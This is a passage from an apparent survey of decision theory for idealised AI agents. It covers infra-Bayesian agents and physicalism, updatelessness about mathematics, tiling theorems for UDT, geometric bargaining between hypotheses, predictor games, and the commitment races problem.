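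The standard in these results is fairly modest. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) considers repeated choices between options with uncertain payoffs, and compares the learner's performance with the worst-case value of the true hypothesis. The paper notes that this is easier than competing with the best hypothesis in hindsight, which some related work requires. An agent can meet the standard and still miss rewards available in its environment.

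Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built the first working infra-Bayesian agent of this kind, for small problems in which choices have no lasting effects. The agent chooses optimally in a version of Newcomb's problem with sums of $1 and $10, taking one box when the predictor's accuracy is above 55% and both when it is lower. But the programmers gave it the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and how the prediction depends on its policy, so it had nothing to learn. An ordinary agent that used the same model to compare policies would make the same choices.

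Another experiment tests caution. One of two options pays more on average, but in a "risky" world it sometimes causes a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has Knightian uncertainty about whether the world is risky. The other agents are Bayesian and choose the action with the highest expected reward. The table gives the median regret compared with an agent that knows the true world:

| Actual share of risky worlds | Infra-Bayesian agent | Bayesian agent, correct prior | Bayesian agent, 1% prior on risk |
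|---|---|---|---|
| **99%** | 9.6 | 9.6 | 609.6 |
| **1%** | 39.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

In the second row, the 1% prior is correct. The infra-Bayesian agent avoids the disaster that a badly wrong prior causes, but when danger is rare, its median regret is about a hundred times the Bayesian agent's. Aryal and colleagues have not yet extended the method to decisions with several steps or to large sets of hypotheses.

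### Agents that are part of the world

So far, the agent and its environment have been separate, exchanging only actions and observations. Physics has no such boundary, and *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) removes it from the theory.

An agent that models the world through its own observations needs both laws of physics and "bridge rules" that translate between physical states and what its camera records. Such an agent also takes some strange hypotheses too seriously, such as "When every pixel goes black, the laws of physics change." This rule is simple in terms of pixels, but covering the camera with a towel shouldn't make the agent doubt physics. In physical terms, the same rule is very complicated because it has to describe the camera.

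A physicalist agent instead has joint beliefs about the physical world and the outputs of programs. It considers *computational universes*, each listing a result for every relevant program, including the agent's own program on each possible input. Most of these lists contain errors. A mathematical function called the *bridge transform* then determines which computations the physical universe runs.

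*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) illustrates this with 7 × 9. If someone works out the product on a calculator, the state of the world depends on the answer, and only lists that give 63 are consistent with it. In that case the universe *instantiates* the computation. If nothing anywhere depends on the product, lists that give 16 or 42 are also consistent with the physical facts, and the agent has to allow for them. The agent's values also concern computations. A selfish agent, for example, cares about which experiences the universe feeds into its program.

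The agent's own output is one of the entries in each list, so physicalism must handle logical counterfactuals directly. To evaluate a policy, the agent keeps only the possibilities in which its program follows that policy and takes the worst of them. In the discussion of the 2021 post, Kosoy explained that this method requires Knightian uncertainty about the agent's own future behaviour. If the agent had an ordinary probability distribution over its behaviour, most policies would contradict it and lead to Nirvana, so they would look perfect. Soares and Fallenstein's Algorithm 1 has a similar fault when it analyses the program that always returns "Low".

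Kosoy and Appel rejected UDT's method of supposing that the program follows a policy on every possible input. They considered it unfair because it would make the agent responsible for copies of itself that someone had started with false memories, and an agent that can't trust its memories can't learn. In their definition, the agent is responsible only for inputs that record a real history, meaning that the universe has run its program at every earlier stage of that history. They called this definition tentative because only one result supported it. They had proved basic properties of the bridge transform but no improved regret bounds for physicalist agents. A year later, Kosoy reported little progress on the open problems but no new problems with the framework.

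### The monotonicity principle

Kosoy considers the *monotonicity principle* the most serious objection to physicalism. Under this principle, an agent's loss can never go up as a result of the universe running more computations. The original bridge transform imposes the principle by always allowing that the universe may run more computations, possibly all of them. If an agent that plans for the worst case wanted to prevent some computation, it would have to plan as though the computation were already running.

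Kosoy gives the example of a selfish agent with no memory that can have only two experiences, seeing a red room or a green room. The universe may run the agent's program on both, on only one, or on neither. The agent can prefer red to green or green to red, but it must rank "both" at least as high as any other case and "neither" no higher than any other. For example, it can't prefer having no experience to seeing the green room.

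For any agent of this kind, the worst outcome is the destruction of the universe, and adding a separate world can never make things worse, whatever happens there. If the agent is selfish, nothing is worse than its own death, and extra copies of it are never bad. Many people, however, think that some lives are worse than death. When a commenter asked how the theory could then describe human values, Kosoy replied, "The short answer is, I don't know." She later wrote that every solution she knew required accepting some strange philosophical conclusion.

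*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* proposes a different bridge transform that removes the restriction. The transform starts from the possibilities in which the universe runs as few computations as the physical facts allow, and adds only the further possibilities needed to make the hypothesis consistent. The post proves that the result is always a valid hypothesis, and that applying the transform to a valid hypothesis leaves it unchanged. An agent that uses this transform can want some computations never to run.

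### Whether UDT was a wrong turn

In 2023, Dai listed several problems that UDT had raised or left open, including how to handle selfish values when an agent has copies and how to apply the theory to humans, who don't have their own source code as its agents do. Dai wrote that nobody had definitively solved any of them, that most were "wide open", and that it was unclear whether UDT was even on the right track.

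Kosoy disagreed that they were wide open and thought they came down to understanding the monotonicity principle and finishing some unpublished work on how infra-Bayesian agents bargain. On selfish values, she noted that a physicalist agent can care only about its own observations, but must value all its copies equally. She defended this by arguing that it is always sensible to commit in advance to caring about one's copies. On source code, she suggested that people may have something like unconscious access to their own, or that a version of the theory could allow uncertainty about it.

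She also argued that progress on infra-Bayesianism supported the view that UDT is "morally" correct, meaning that its underlying intuition and many of its recommendations are largely justified even if none of the old formalizations is right. Infra-Bayesianism's agreement with UDT on problems like counterfactual mugging is weaker evidence for this than it may seem, because one of Kosoy and Appel's three requirements in 2020 was that the theory could represent UDT's problems, and they devised the Nirvana trick to meet it. Appel's observation that the trick later emerged from the mathematics is better evidence, because it suggests that a theory designed only for learning might have led to the same results.

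Dai was not persuaded, but admitted to not having studied the mathematics in detail. In Dai's experience, philosophical approaches that seem close to a solution tend to run into new problems, and some people who had examined this one in detail were less optimistic. During the exchange, Kosoy withdrew some of her claims about the bargaining work. In that work, agents gradually lower their demands, much as modal UDT searches from the best outcome to the worst.

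They also disagreed about where an agent's prior should come from. Dai said it would be unsatisfying if the choice were subjective or arbitrary. Kosoy replied that the choice is subjective, because no prior does best in every universe. For AI alignment, she proposed that a system learn its user's prior, starting from some natural measure of how simple each hypothesis is. She expected different reasonable measures to give similar results.

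## Whether an agent should be updateless about mathematics

Dai and Kosoy's question about where a prior should come from gets harder when the prior also covers mathematics. An updateless agent chooses its policy without using what it has learned about a coin toss, but it is less obvious that the agent should also ignore what it has worked out about arithmetic.

The standard test is counterfactual mugging with a binary digit of π in place of the coin. Omega picks a distant digit that the agent has not yet calculated. If the digit is 0, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it is 1, Omega pays the agent $100, provided the agent would have paid on a 0. The agent hears these rules and calculates that the digit is 0, and Omega asks for the $10.

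When the payoff depends on a coin flip, the agent pays to benefit in a world that might have existed. Here the agent would receive the $100 only in a world where π has a different digit, and no such world is possible. An agent that pays anyway is *logically updateless*, meaning it chooses using the beliefs it had before it did the calculation.

### Why a digit might be like a coin

The main argument for paying is that the agent would have committed to it beforehand, and this doesn't depend on where the uncertainty comes from. Before the calculation, the agent considered both digits equally likely. An agent that can rewrite its own code, and expects to refuse later, would rewrite itself to pay. So a designer who wants the agent's decision procedure to last would do better to design it to pay from the start.

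Uncertainty about mathematics is also hard to separate from uncertainty about the physical world. In a deterministic world, the laws of physics and the starting conditions fix the result of a coin toss, so a reasoner who knew them could calculate it much as one calculates a digit of π. Dai's original theory did not separate the two, since its "mathematical intuition" treats the physical universe as one more program.

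However, Omega's prediction now requires a logical counterfactual, because Omega has to work out what the agent would do on finding a 0 where π has a 1. *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* proposes a substitute for updatelessness that assumes a trusted set of axioms for logical counterfactuals. The agent uses these axioms to work out how other strategies would have fared. Garrabrant treated logical counterfactuals and updatelessness as separate obstacles to a decision theory based on logical inductors.

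The agent also needs a way to choose which earlier beliefs to use. A logical inductor's early prices can be almost anything. If its early price for "the digit is 0" were 95 cents, paying would look like an average loss of $4.50, and the agent would refuse because of an arbitrary price. It can't simply wait for reliable prices, because by then they may already reflect the digit's actual value.

### Universal inductors

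Soon after the paper on logical inductors came out, Garrabrant introduced *universal inductors* while working on a logically updateless UDT. Unlike an ordinary logical inductor, which receives a steady supply of theorems, a universal inductor receives none. Its sentences concern the bits of an infinite string of 0s and 1s, and every day its prices form a probability distribution over such strings. To reason about arithmetic, one lets each bit stand for a sentence and conditions on the theorems of PA. Conditioning on the theorems of a different system gives a reasoner for that system.

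This seemed to supply what UDT needed, with the distribution before any conditioning as the prior and the theorems as the observations. Garrabrant tried to build such an agent from two parts. A deductive process outputs logical facts, and a decision process chooses a policy, which assigns an action to every list of facts that the deductive process might output. The decision process picks the policy with the highest expected utility under the unconditioned inductor, and the agent then applies that policy to the facts it actually has.

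Garrabrant explained why this fails on the π mugging. A short program can print the digits of π forever. A program that prints π for a million digits and then departs from it has to be longer, because it must also specify the departure. Universal inductors give higher probability to strings with short programs, so after seeing enough early digits, a powerful one gives high probability to the true later digits, even without being told that it is reasoning about PA. The agent's prior therefore already favours the true value of the digit it was supposed to be ignorant of.

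Garrabrant concluded that the construction makes the agent uncertain about which logical theory it is in, when it should be uncertain about the results of computations. He came to see uncertainty about theories as mostly a distraction. A commenter thought it had been a useful stand-in for uncertainty about computations, since asking what an imaginary halting oracle would output resembles asking what a very long computation would output.

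### Appel's doubts

In *Doubts about Updatelessness*, Appel looked at what an agent with a universal inductor would do and found that it does rather well. Suppose Omega asks the agent for $1 if a distant digit of π is 0, and pays it $2 if the digit is 1 and the agent would have paid on seeing a 0. The agent has seen the early digits of π and is almost sure of the distant one. If the digit is 1, the agent expects a policy of paying on 0 to earn nearly $2, so it adopts the policy and collects the reward. If the digit is 0, it expects the same policy to lose nearly $1, so it refuses to pay and loses nothing.

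One might object that the agent couldn't tell that the 0 was false, because in a world where the digit was 0, its own calculation would also give 0. Appel replied that this world is hard to describe. The traders in a universal inductor calculate π in every efficient way, including with encrypted methods, random sampling and programs that check themselves for tampering. To make all of them output a false digit, Omega would have to change the mathematics they rely on, then the mathematics connected with that, and eventually all of mathematics.

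Omega could instead change only the calculations of π that it recognizes. Suppose the digit is really 1, and Omega simulates two agents with the digit set to 0. The first agent's traders calculate π in ways Omega fails to recognize, so it still believes the digit is 1, concludes that the 0 is fake, and pays. The second agent's traders use familiar methods, so it believes the 0 and refuses. Omega rewards only the first agent because of how the two do arithmetic. Appel considered this unfair in the decision theorist's sense, because it rewards a way of thinking rather than a choice. On this view, the π mugging is about influencing whatever program the predictor runs, and the agent need not care about impossible worlds.

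Appel also worked out when an agent should look at evidence before choosing its policy. Suppose a clue is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the bit that decides the mugging matches the clue 75% of the time. The stakes are again $2 and $1.

- If the agent ignores the clue and always pays, it expects ½ × $2 − ½ × $1 = $0.50.
- If it pays only when the clue is 1, it expects ½ × (¾ × $2 − ¼ × $1) = $0.625.

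Looking at the clue is worthwhile if Omega keeps it the same when imagining the bit coming out differently. If Omega changes the clue along with the bit, the agent should choose its policy without looking. Appel proved more generally that, for ordinary probabilities, information the predictor holds fixed never lowers the value of the best policy. The proof doesn't quite cover logical inductors, but it suggests that an agent should use all the mathematics that stays the same in the predictor's hypothetical.

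Computing power is another obstacle, because UDT 1.1 has to compare so many policies. In the later series *UDT1.01* (Diffractor 2024), Appel tries to make UDT work with less computing power and gives an algorithm in the eighth part.

Appel argued there that earlier work had stalled because it allowed every possible environment, including ones that reward an agent only if it would obey orders in every conceivable situation. No agent can learn to do well in every environment in such a class. Those formulas avoided the difficulty by putting a complete description of the environment into the prior. A UDT1.01 agent instead adds up separate estimates of an action's ordinary effects on the future, its effects on the past through earlier predictions of the action, and its effects on other branches. A further term corrects for the special power of early commitments, which the agent's earlier self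 expected its later self to overlook.

In 2023, Martín Soto and Demski instead added rationality conditions to logical induction until they could specify a version of UDT. Demski and colleagues later judged this version "not a very good one".

### When a UDT agent leaves itself alone

The case for paying relies on the idea that agents who update will want to rewrite themselves. Demski and colleagues knew of no published proof that UDT agents would not want to do the same, and *Understanding Trust* was meant to provide one. They say a set of properties *tiles* if an agent with those properties is not motivated to change them.

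In this model, some actions modify the agent by fixing how it will respond to particular observations. Each of these actions has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but leaves the agent unmodified. For example, a robot could pretend to solder its own circuits instead of soldering them. Any policy that includes self-modification therefore has an *effective policy*, which produces the same outward behaviour without self-modification.

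For UDT 1.1, the proof needs only one assumption, *policy fairness*, which says that a policy's expected utility depends only on its effective behaviour. Any self-modifying policy then has the same expected utility as its effective policy, which contains no self-modification, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Some assumption like this is necessary because an environment could punish agents for not modifying themselves.

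Demski and colleagues found this result unsatisfying because UDT 1.1 settles every response in one calculation, so no earlier self has to trust a later one. They wanted a theorem in which an agent can trust its later self without predicting exactly what that self will do, a requirement that Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called the Vingean principle in 2013. UDT 1.0 fits this requirement better because it works out each response when the observation arrives.

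UDT 1.0 can also get stuck, as when it presses the red button twice for $5 because it expects itself to press red. An agent that foresaw this would want to change itself. The second theorem therefore adds *policy coordination*, which requires that if some policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each action in that policy also looks at least as good as the agent's own action in that situation. With this and policy fairness, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers to modify itself. But this result depends almost entirely on the new assumption, which in effect is that the agent regards its own decisions as good.

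The third theorem has the agent reason about how it makes decisions. It requires five assumptions:

- *Limited self-modification*: a self-modifying action fixes the response to exactly one other observation, and that response can't be another self-modification.
- *Fine-grained fairness*: modifying oneself to do something later is worth the same as pretending to, given that one will do that thing anyway.
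- *Faith in joint argmax*: suppose the agent knows only that its later action belongs to the best pair of actions, one for now and one for later. It must expect to do at least as well as if it had been told which action that was.
- *Action coordination*: the agent is certain that the later action that looks best by itself is also the one in the best pair.
- *Knowledge of decision procedure*: the agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0, although it needn't know which actions this will produce.

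The proof shows that the agent can do at least as well without a modification that would force some later action.

1. By fine-grained fairness, the modification is worth as much as pretending to modify itself and then taking the later action anyway.
2. That combination is worth no more than the best pair of an ordinary action now and any action later.
3. By faith in joint argmax, the agent expects at least as much if it chooses well now and knows only that its later action will come from the best pair.
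4. By action coordination, this later action is the one that looks best by itself.
5. By knowledge of its decision procedure, the agent is already certain that it will take that action. It therefore expects at least as much from its best ordinary action now as from the modification.

This comes closer to the Vingean principle, but Demski and colleagues admit that faith in joint argmax almost violates it. The agent must know, or overestimate, how good its later action will be, even if it doesn't know what the action is. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. The agent must also estimate its own estimates, and the best available framework for this can't be run in practice. An appendix proves a fourth theorem with different versions of two assumptions, one of which says that learning one response never changes which action is best elsewhere.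 Demski and colleagues thought the theorem in the main text was better.

A commenter on a 2024 essay by Demski had already described a case that could violate fine-grained fairness. Suppose people program an AI to take some action, and compare this with a superintelligence choosing the same action a thousand years later. The programmers' decision is probably correlated with those of other humans and other evolved species, while the superintelligence's is probably correlated with those of other superintelligences. Forcing the action in advance could therefore have different consequences from letting the superintelligence choose it later. Demski agreed that ruling this out requires a big assumption, but thought UDT needed one like it.

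*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* weakens the third theorem's most demanding assumption. If the agent underestimates its later action by at most ε, no modification looks better by more than ε. For agents like those in Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer's theory, the average error shrinks to zero as they learn.

The result still needs limited self-modification and fine-grained fairness, plus a condition that connects decisions in different situations. One version assumes that the agent's actions in the two situations are independent. Another drops this assumption, but then the agent may settle on a policy that isn't the best overall. A third has the agent try every pair of ordinary actions infinitely often, which would be reckless if any of them could be disastrous.

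All these theorems define the value of a modification in terms of the agent's own beliefs. They show that a UDT agent can see no reason to modify itself, even if its beliefs are foolish. This stability might be a drawback for an agent whose early views about mathematics are nearly arbitrary.

### How much a bad prior has to matter

Demski and colleagues call the prior of such an agent "terrible". They hope it need not do much harm, because an updateless agent often behaves as though it had updated. Their example is a counterfactual mugging with a biased coin. The agent starts out considering every degree of bias equally likely, and Omega lets it watch some practice tosses before the real one. As before, Omega asks for $10 if the coin lands heads and may pay $100 if it lands tails.

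In Version A, Omega bases the reward on what the agent would have done *after the practice tosses it actually saw*. If the probability of heads given those tosses is *p*, paying is worth 100(1 − *p*) − 10*p* dollars on average, so the agent should pay if *p* is below 10/11 and refuse if it is above. With this prior, the probability of another head after *n* heads and no tails is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After eight heads, *p* is 9/10, and paying is still worth $1 on average. After ten, *p* is 11/12, and paying loses about 83 cents on average.

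In Version B, the reward depends on the agent's total probability of paying over all the practice tosses it might have seen, so the agent should pay no matter which tosses it saw, as it would with a fair coin. UDT 1.1 gives the right answer in both versions without updating. It uses the practice tosses when Omega's hypothetical keeps them fixed, which agrees with Appel's result about the clue.

UDT generally acts as though it had updated on an observation if its choice after that observation has almost no effect on how likely the other branches are or how well things go in them. Demski and colleagues would like an agent's mathematical beliefs to work the same way, so that a poor early guess about a digit of π would matter only when some predictor had made it matter. They don't know how to achieve this, partly because an agent can change its mind about a digit just by thinking, and it isn't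 clear what counts as an observation in that case.

One proposal is to treat the agent's entire list of current beliefs as the observation, so that a policy assigns an action to each list of beliefs the agent might have. But on any day, a logical inductor sets meaningful prices only for a finite set of sentences, and a sentence listing all those prices is much longer than any sentence in the set. The inductor therefore has no useful prices for sentences about which beliefs it will hold tomorrow, and UDT needs those prices to compare policies.

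Eisenstat proposed a repair called *Bayesian logical induction*. The logical induction criterion restricts only the prices of shorter sentences, so Eisenstat was free to set the prices of long ones, and did so by two main rules. Conditional on "tomorrow's price list will be Q", the agent must give every sentence the price it has in Q. Today's price for a sentence must also equal the average of its possible prices tomorrow, weighted by how likely each price list is. For example, if the agent gives a 60% chance to a price of 70 cents tomorrow and a 40% chance to 20 cents, today's price must be 50 cents. Each day's change in prices is then an ordinary Bayesian update on the new price list.

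These rules still permit an absurd solution, in which the agent is always certain that its prices will never change. Every real change would then be an update on something it had considered impossible. Demski and colleagues therefore think more rules are needed. They suggest requiring the expected values of two quantities to add up to the expected value of their sum. Soto suggested that an agent confident in a general statement should be equally confident in each instance of it, however long the sentence. Demski and colleagues conjecture that some combination of these suggestions would let UDT 1.0 work under mathematical uncertainty, but they conclude that logical induction as it stands does not support a suitable version of UDT.

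### The case against

Soto came to think that a cleverer prior would not remove the difficulty. An agent that updates risks learning something it would have done better not to act on, such as the digit of π or a rival's commitment, while an agent that refuses to update keeps acting on its early opinions forever. An agent can choose differently in different problems, but in any single problem it cannot have the benefits of both learning and commitment.

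An agent that knew which updates were safe could avoid this dilemma, but Soto argued that no general method can identify them, because some predictor might punish the agent for using any given fact, including a fact about its own beliefs. He therefore thought researchers should study the priors humans have and the environment they live in. He expected that work to be messier than a formal theory and to rely more on judgement.

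In 2025 Cole Wyeth criticized updatelessness more directly. He argued that a prior that captures nothing about reality is just a set of mistaken beliefs. Ordinary learners can usually live with such a prior because evidence corrects them, and people who start with different reasonable priors tend to end up agreeing. An updateless agent loses that protection. The harm depends on how far back the agent goes for its beliefs, and the UDT researchers Wyeth spoke to did not agree on how far that should be. On the strictest reading, the agent keeps every commitment it would have made before it existed, when it knew nothing about the universe.

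Wyeth thought that extending the idea to mathematics makes this much worse, because an agent might follow a stupid strategy forever because of one early mathematical mistake. Suppose an agent starts out 99% sure that some large number is prime, agrees to a series of bets on that basis, and later factors the number. An ordinary agent would then stop betting, but a strictly updateless one would continue if the policy looked good at the start, even though it now knows the factors. Wyeth said that he wouldn't build a robot that way or act that way himself.

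Wyeth's alternative is an agent that uses EDT to choose whole policies based on everything it currently knows, and makes commitments when it sees a use for them. In the π mugging, this agent would commit to paying if it heard about Omega's offer before calculating the digit, but would refuse if it first heard of the offer afterwards. It gives up the gains from problems it failed to anticipate, and Wyeth thought it reasonable not to expect more of an agent.

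Wyeth admitted that this proposal also has problems. An agent that can rewrite itself from the moment of its creation might lock in a policy while it still knows almost nothing, and would then be no better off than a UDT agent. He hoped the agent would have to learn a good deal of mathematics before it saw any reason to rewrite itself. EDT also doesn't tile, so the agent might go through a series of increasingly obscure modifications. Wyeth called the scheme "ramshackle", but thought there might be no cleaner theory.

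### Open-minded updatelessness

Demski had accepted much of this criticism before Wyeth made it, and tried to keep UDT's advantages while letting the prior change. The approach goes back to a 2023 proposal by Nicolas Macé, Jesse Clifton and a co-author, which allowed an agent to revise its prior when it thinks of a new possibility or reflects on how to set priors. LessWrong's entry *Open-Minded Updatelessness* describes the approach as allowing some changes in probabilities without fully updating on evidence.

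Demski's 2024 essay begins with a repeated mugging. Omega asks for $100, having promised $10,000 if a coin had landed the other way, and the agent pays. A week later Omega makes the same offer, based on the *same* toss, and says it will return every week. UDT pays forever because the calculation is the same each time. Demski expected many readers to feel foolish by the hundredth payment, especially if Omega had used a digit of π instead of a coin. Some readers did not, and one pointed out that a single mugging that required weekly payments would be no different.

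Another of Demski's examples proved more persuasive. Suppose an agent's prior gives a 50% chance that it will live in a world of lizards, who greatly reward agents that would update in the ordinary way in any world. The agent then learns that it is on Earth, where there are no lizards. If the lizards' reward is large enough, under UDT it will still refuse every counterfactual mugging on Earth, because that policy earns the reward in the lizard world, even though the agent knows it is not there. An agent needs a broad prior to learn what sort of world it is in, and a broad prior contains many hypotheses of this kind.

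One commenter replied that ordinary Bayesians have the same problem, since they might believe that a god rewards people after death for not eating apples. Demski agreed, but thought agents who update have more ways of dealing with such beliefs. Another commenter suggested that for every world that rewards some behaviour, there could be one that punishes it. Demski conceded that he had overstated the danger, but doubted that everything would cancel out.

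Demski proposed a condition called *eventual learning*. At each time, the agent follows UDT using the beliefs it held at some earlier time, and that earlier time moves forward without limit. If the delay is long enough, the agent still pays in muggings that use fresh coins, but it eventually stops paying in those that use an old coin. Demski offered this condition to show the conflict between UDT and learning, without claiming that rationality requires it.

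The obvious reply is that any updating gives the agent a reason to rewrite itself so that it doesn't update. Demski answered that this argument assumes the agent has the right prior. We might build a UDT agent with exactly our values while knowing only that our own prior is one of two candidates, one of which would lead to disaster by our standards. We would then want the agent to find out which prior is ours and use it, which requires updating on that question. We are in the same position ourselves, because we are still working out which prior we endorse.

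Slepnev doubted that this case requires a new theory. If one envelope contains $100, the other costs $10,000, and a long calculation shows which is which, an ordinary UDT agent does the calculation and opens the right one. Demski replied by distinguishing two kinds of hypothesis in *Geometric UDT* (2025). An AI is unsure whether people value puppies or rainbows, with even odds, and will find out within seconds of starting up. Filling a universe with rainbows is worth 100 if rainbows are what people value, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. The table gives the expected utility of each policy:

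| Policy | Each hypothesis cares only about its own world | Each hypothesis cares about both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| **Always make puppies** | 45 | 90 |
| **Always make rainbows** | 50 | 100 |
| **Make what people value** | 95 | 95 |
| **Make the other thing** | 0 | 95 |

In the middle column, UDT does what Slepnev expected. In the right-hand column, it makes rainbows even after learning that people value puppies. Appel called hypotheses of the second kind "nosy neighbors" because they assign value to what happens in worlds where they are false. They are hard to exclude because a world in which people value puppies could contain a detailed simulation of one in which people value rainbows, and mathematics arguably contains a description of both.

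*Geometric UDT* treats the hypotheses as parties to a negotiation. If they can't agree, the agent does what an ordinary updating agent would do. Otherwise it chooses the policy that maximizes the *product* of their gains over that fallback, a rule economists call the Nash bargaining solution. No hypothesis can therefore do worse than it would under updating. In the right-hand column, more puppies means fewer rainbows, so no hypothesis can gain without another losing, and the agent stays with the fallback. Its expected utility is 95 instead of 100, but it no longer makes rainbows for people who want puppies.

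Demski had earlier tried a similar calculation on the repeated mugging. The agent has $500, and Omega will come five times about the same toss. This time the fallback is $0, so the agent multiplies the money it would end up with in each branch:

| Payments | Money if Omega asks | Money if Omega rewards | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | $500 | $500 | 0.25 million |
| **1** | $400 | $10,500 | 4.2 million |
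| **2** | $300 | $20,500 | 6.15 million |
| **3** | $200 | $30,500 | 6.1 million |
| **4** | $100 | $40,500 | 4.05 million |
| **5** | $0 | $50,500 | 0 |

UDT pays all five times because that gives the highest average. The bargaining agent pays twice. Demski took this as a sign that an agent can have some of the benefits of both learning and commitment. Soto answered that an agent that pays twice and refuses three times has still made an all-or-nothing choice on each occasion. Demski saw no contradiction between the two views. They disagreed instead about whether a general theory could be of any use in dividing the occasions between paying and refusing.

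The drawback of the bargaining approach is that its policy, though always best under *some* prior, is usually not best under the agent's own. A commenter on *Geometric UDT* therefore objected that if both hypotheses give all worlds equal weight, the agent ought to make rainbows, which take fewer resources. Demski agreed that this would be right if the even odds expressed a settled preference for both things. But he meant them to express ignorance about which one people value, and in that case making rainbows risks an avoidable disaster.

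The method also fails when two hypotheses are exact opposites. No policy can benefit both, so the product of the gains is never above zero, and the agent becomes indifferent between its fallback and policies that would help every other hypothesis. With a broad enough set of hypotheses, every hypothesis has an opposite and no bargain is possible. Demski expects this problem to be common in systems built with machine learning, and suggests limiting the bargain to a large enough coalition of hypotheses, chosen so that it almost certainly includes the true one.

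## Whether one decision theory can be best when agents predict each other

The bargaining in *Geometric UDT* takes place inside one agent, so a designer can choose the rule that the parties follow. Separate agents may not share a designer, and each may be trying to predict the other. The goal in the 2014 agenda was a procedure that always finds the best action available to a given agent in a given environment. It is not obvious that such a procedure can exist when the environment contains other agents that reason about this one, perhaps by the same procedure.

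### A game that the better predictor loses

Soares and Fallenstein give an example that Slepnev devised in 2011. A human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise neither gets anything. The agent can simulate the human completely. The human can't simulate the agent, but has heard that it is a very powerful predictor and expects it to adapt to whatever number the human writes. The human therefore writes 9.

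Algorithm 1 goes through the agent's possible payoffs from highest to lowest. A proof in PA can follow the steps of the human's reasoning and show that the human writes 9, so the agent would get nothing by writing any number above 1. The highest payoff for which the agent finds a proof is $1, so it writes 1 and the human gets $9. Soares and Fallenstein found it unsatisfactory that more predictive power can harm an agent.

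A reader objected that a UDT agent would think about its policy and refuse to be the sort of agent that writes 1 when it foresees a 9. Another replied that proof-based UDT does write 1, by definition, and that the hard part is writing an algorithm that reasons as the objector described.

The problem comes from the counterfactual. The human wrote 9 because of a general fact about the agent's algorithm, so a more stubborn algorithm might have faced a 5. But the agent proves that the human writes 9 by working through the human's reasoning, and the agent's own number doesn't appear in that proof. The agent therefore holds the 9 fixed in every case it compares. However, an agent that insists on $5 gets nothing if the human writes 9 without checking the agent's algorithm.

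### Agent Simulates Predictor

In a variant of Newcomb's problem called Agent Simulates Predictor, extra computing power costs the agent almost a million dollars. Gary Drescher described the problem, and Slepnev built a formal model of it. The predictor has modest computing power but can reason about the agent in general terms. The agent has enough power to simulate the predictor, so it can find out whether the second box is full. Once it knows, taking both boxes brings in $1,000 more either way, so it takes both. The predictor can foresee this without running the agent, and leaves the box empty. A weaker agent that couldn't simulate the predictor might have taken one box and got the million.

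*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, a post by the forum user orthonormal, compares two formal versions of Newcomb's problem. In each version, one player searches for proofs in PA and the other searches in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which are strong enough to prove that PA is sound. The agent looks for a proof that some action yields $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0, and takes the first action for which it finds one. The predictor fills the second box only if it proves that the agent will take that box alone.

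| | Predictor searches | Agent searches | Agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent trusts predictor** | all proofs in PA | proofs in ZFC up to length *N* | $1,000,000 |
| **Agent simulates predictor** | proofs in ZFC up to length *N* | all proofs in PA | $1,000 |

In the first version, ZFC proves that whatever PA proves about the agent is true. The agent's search is finite, so if the agent takes one box, PA can prove it by tracing the run. Together, these facts give a short ZFC proof that the box is full exactly when the agent takes one box. For a large enough *N*, the agent finds a proof that taking one box yields $1,000,000, and finds no proof of a higher payoff.

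In the second version, the predictor's search is the finite one, so PA can prove its result. If the box is full, PA proves that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000, which is the first thing the agent looks for. If the box is empty, PA proves that taking both yields $1,000 and does not prove that either choice yields more. The agent takes both boxes in either case, and ZFC has a short proof of this, so the predictor leaves the box empty.

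Proof-based UDT therefore gets the million when its axioms prove the predictor's axioms consistent and it can't run the predictor's search. It fails when it can run the search but can't prove the axioms consistent. A commenter suggested that taking both boxes might be right in that case, because the agent doesn't know that the predictor's axioms are consistent, but still found it worrying that PA proves that taking one box yields nothing and never proves that it yields the million. A program that always took one box would have got the million, so proof-based UDT missed a better available output.

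The formal versions of UDT have no step at which the agent decides to stop thinking. Demski added one in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017). In problem *n*, the agent first runs a logical inductor for a short time, *f*(*n*), and uses the inductor's prices at that point to choose a policy. The policy is a program that takes the inductor's later prices as input and returns an action. The agent then runs the inductor for longer and takes the action the policy returns.

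If *f*(*n*) is small enough, the predictor can follow the calculation that chooses the agent's policy, but not the rest of the agent's reasoning. The agent's early beliefs reflect this, so it chooses a policy of taking one box. If the predictor fills the box whenever it is at least 95% sure that the agent will take one box, the agent instead takes one box slightly more than 95% of the time and both boxes otherwise, which gains it about $50 on average.

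Demski called the method a "dirty trick". The agent has to choose its policy after its beliefs become sensible but before it learns anything it would do better to ignore, and nothing in the theory determines when that is. In another of his examples, a creator builds an agent to plant flowers and runs it only if the agent will predictably plant them. The agent would rather plant flowers, at some loss to itself, than never exist. But it sees a reason to plant them only if it chooses its policy before working out that it exists. No setting helps with the troll bridge, because if *f*(*n*) keeps growing, the agent will eventually find the proof that stops it from crossing.

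Demski concluded from this that an agent gets a different counterfactual picture of what its choice would affect at each level of processing power, and that none of these pictures is uniquely correct. If that is right, "the best available action" isn't fully defined until someone says how much the agent has already worked out.

### Commitment races

If an agent can gain by fixing its policy before it thinks too hard about a predictor, so can other agents. Daniel Kokotajlo described the danger in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). An agent that chooses entirely by expected consequences, and doesn't care how its options came about, will make a threat if it expects the victim to give in, and will give in to a credible threat from someone else. Each such agent therefore wants to commit before the other does. In the game of chicken, for example, the driver who first throws the steering wheel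 out of the window wins, because the other driver then does better to swerve.

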